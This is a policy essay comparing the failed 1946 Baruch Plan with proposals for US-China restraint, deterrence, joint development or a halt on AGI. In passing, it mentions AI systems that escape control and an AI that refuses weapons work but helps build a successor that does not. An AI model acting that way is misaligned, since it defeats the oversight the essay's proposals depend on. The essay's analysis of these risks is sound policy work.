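Scientists called for international control of atomic energy before the first bomb was ready. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". After Hiroshima, international control quickly gained support. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came round to it when he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with Soviet diplomats. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, provided that on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

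Byrnes then asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on American policy. A board of consultants did most of the work under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics.

The first steps in making power station fuel and bomb explosive are the same, and the consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop governments from secretly making bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be left with all of them.

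Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), reports that Acheson saw the plan mainly as a way to warn countries that another had started its own bomb programme, so that they would have time to react. The plan's weak point was denaturing, which other scientists and General Groves rightly criticised as impractical soon after the report came out in March 1946.

### Who would give up what, and when

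Lilienthal's group had wanted to leave the timetable to the negotiators, because writing one down would suggest that Americans did not trust the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee insisted on adding stages. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union still had a huge army, so giving up the bomb at once would make the Soviet Union the stronger power. Groves asked where Americans would stand if someone "suddenly doublecrossed them".

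| Proposal | First step | When the United States would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Scientists share basic research | Last, after inspections had begun |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Survey of the world's uranium and thorium | In the final stage, on a date to be negotiated |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of raw materials | Once the Authority's controls were working |
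| Soviet Union, June 1946 | Treaty banning atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He kept most of it but left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

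Baruch's most important change was to add punishment, which the report had deliberately left out. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was pointless to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly back down.

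Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made a more serious objection to Truman that July. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both first, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have stopped after the early stages having given up very little. They blame Baruch for it, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already made a survey of raw materials the first step, so going back to that plan would not have solved the problem.

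Inspections also endangered the Soviet Union more directly, because they could have shown American planners where to find its atomic plants.

### The Soviet reply

Baruch presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had, and only then work out how to verify compliance. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

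Soviet diplomats were blunter in private. A. A. Sobolev told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspections even if the United States stopped making bombs.

Soviet leaders did pay attention to how this looked. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed on 9 November. The cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union later described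 inspections as periodic visits to plants that governments had declared, and said almost nothing about how to find secret ones.

At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals were never adopted because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet test. The United States and the Soviet Union had both worked on their bombs throughout the talks.

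### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these events for lessons about AI and concluded that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was a conflict between openness and security, since any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. Another was Stalin, who had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned it.

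American support for international control was also shallow. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. By the middle of 1946, the administration had lost any hope it had for international control, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have produced an agreement. That would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and being succeeded by more accommodating leaders.

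Wu puts more of the blame on how the United States negotiated, criticising it for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI attributes the failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and thinks future AI agreements should make it easier for them to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also stresses sovereignty, but holds that Stalin was not going to accept any plan that limited it.

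The evidence favours the pessimists, though we can't be certain because nobody tested whether Stalin would have accepted a plan in which the United States stopped making bombs on the first day. His own bomb programme was already one of the country's highest priorities, and he strongly opposed letting foreign inspectors in. A more generous offer would also have had to get through a Senate that was nervous about disclosing anything. At most, a fairer plan would probably have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing.

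The Baruch Plan of 1946 did not stop the Soviet Union from pursuing its own bomb programme. It is not evidence about whether a similar offer would prevent an attack, because Stalin was not planning one.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the episode. A government with a monopoly seriously discussed giving it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. They think a shocking new technology and a sense of international crisis can make radical proposals respectable, though the support may not last. But they list reasons why AI would be harder to control. It is commercial and hard to observe, and its dangers are less obvious than the destruction of a city. Once a state can retaliate reliably, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

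### Promises a much stronger state would keep

Baruch offered to give up the weapon. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could instead keep a decisive advantage in AI and still convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They call this restraint and recommend considering it because it might spare the United States a preventive war.

A promise on its own requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would make it too. Political scientists look instead for costly signals, which are actions that a government would take only if it meant what it said. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why most of these would fail. Suppose that dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 40 in a preventive war. If the government can prevent the war by accepting a loss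 in advance, the restrained one will accept a loss of up to 40. The aggressive one will accept up to 140, because it avoids the war and also gets the chance to dominate. Accepting the loss therefore does not reassure its rival. Losses that the government must bear later, whatever it does, also fail to reassure the rival.

A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful. If the aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking its word, a penalty of 30 still leaves it with a gain of 70, but a penalty of 100 or more leaves it with none. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest a more tangible penalty, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips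 if the United States attacked. But a much stronger United States might be able to take them back by force, or might have become rich enough to afford losing them.

The other approach is to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that could not or would not design weapons for a disarming strike, or it might build weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. These ideas depend on technology that does not exist, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report depended on denaturing. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

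Before a rival could rely on such a guarantee, it would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help with an attack. It would also have to verify that no other powerful systems exist, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

Patell and Guest also suggest measures the United States could take sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI should behave, or give Congress more say over first strikes, including covert ones. They do not expect any of these measures to be enough on its own.

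They identify two obstacles that affect nearly all of these signals. The first is the power shift, since a promise or penalty that binds the United States today may not bind it once it is far stronger. The second, which they call a type shift, is a change in what a government wants. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious when domination is within reach.

The strongest objection to restraint is therefore that a rival would find it least convincing when most afraid. Patell and Guest accept this but point out that a real rival would probably be uncertain. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get that advantage, and a 50% chance that the United States would then try to crush the rival. The overall risk is 12.5%, and measures that halved the last probability would cut it to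 about 6%. If the rival were already certain of the first two, the same measures would still leave a risk of 25%. So a modest signal of restraint could be enough to keep the peace, but only if the rival doubted that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage.

### The two obstacles in 1946

The order of Baruch's stages would have shifted power towards the United States. The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium at the start and could not have made it secret again, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end, after building more. Stalin would then have had to trust a United States that was better armed and knew far more about his programme to carry out the final stage, when the only penalty for stopping was bad publicity.

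The Americans had the same worry in reverse, since disarming first would have left them facing a stronger Soviet army. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal to scatter the Authority's plants was meant to address this by leaving each side with some of them if the other broke the agreement, but it could not have distributed the Americans' experience of building bombs.

American intentions also changed quickly. Within about a year, Roosevelt died, Byrnes moved from hoping to exploit the bomb to proposing international control, and Baruch took over from the people who had written the plan. Holloway recounts that in September 1948 Truman endorsed NSC 30, a policy paper concluding that the United States had to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively.

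Britain's experience shows that even a close ally could not count on an American promise. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would continue full atomic collaboration after the war. In April 1946, two months before Baruch's speech, Truman told the British that he took the agreement to cover only basic science, and that summer Congress made most of the rest illegal. Roosevelt may well have meant what he signed, but he could not bind his successor or Congress. Stalin had much less reason than Churchill to expect the United States to keep its promises.

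### Making an attack pointless

Two proposals from RAND rely less on trust. In one of them, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

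The United States could pursue AGI Rideout without China's agreement, so China would not have to verify a promise. China would still want to know whether the new defences were purely defensive, because a country that can block its rival's weapons can attack more safely. This is the strongest objection to the strategy. AGI Rideout would also do little to reduce a rival's fear of domination, since the United States would continue towards AGI at full speed.

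Michael Mazarr's alternative, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds some reassurance. He calls it "Resilient Equilibrium" and presents it as a reply to MAIM. Its four parts are:

- formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes
- better intelligence about the other side's progress and about AI accidents and misuse
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind
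- resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting data centres and preparing society for serious disruption

Resilience is the most important part. Mazarr argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, and he wants the same to be true of attacks on AI.

China would have to verify that the United States was not preparing to sabotage its programme. That would be very hard, because hackers who collect intelligence from a laboratory's network could often use the same access to damage it. The second part of Mazarr's plan calls for as much intelligence as possible, and collecting it could make the first part less believable. Hiding data centres would protect them but also make a rival wonder what was in them.

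The main objection to Mazarr's plan is that it assumes superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, neither country need fear sudden defeat, and the greater dangers are terrorists using AI or systems that escape control. Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change this, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief in one. His plan would then depend mostly on a promise not to attack, made by a government that believed its survival was at stake.

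### Building AGI together, or not at all

The obstacle posed by a shift in power would largely disappear if neither country gained a lead. One way to achieve this is joint development, in which rivals build AGI together and share the results. The Acheson-Lilienthal Authority, which would have done the dangerous research itself, is the closest precedent.

Each partner would have to verify that the others had no secret project and had not tampered with the shared system. The strongest objection to a shared project is that a partner could leave and take the work with it. The Manhattan Project was a joint effort with Britain, and it let in Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Someone who left a shared AGI project with the model's weights would take far more than Fuchs did. Giving every partner its own data centres, as the Authority would have spread its plants, might stop any one of them from gaining much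 by leaving. But if the project broke up, the partners would resume the race much closer to AGI.

Alternatively, both countries could agree to halt before AGI. Katzke and Futerman favour refraining from developing superintelligence altogether. A mutual halt addresses the power shift better than restraint does, because no state has to trust another that has already become overwhelmingly strong. It does not address changing intentions, since a later government could resume development.

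Gromyko proposed a halt of this kind with verification to follow, and the United States had good reason to refuse. For AGI, each country would have to check that the other was not training models beyond an agreed limit in its known data centres, and that it had no hidden ones. Inspections would expose company secrets, but they would reveal less to an attacker than inspections would have in 1946, because satellites can already find large data centres. Neither the talks between Trump and Xi nor Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has led to such inspections.

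The strongest objection to a halt is that cheating could be hard to detect and might give a country the decisive advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement would also become harder to verify over time if better training methods allowed a country to build AGI with fewer chips, because a secret project could then be smaller.
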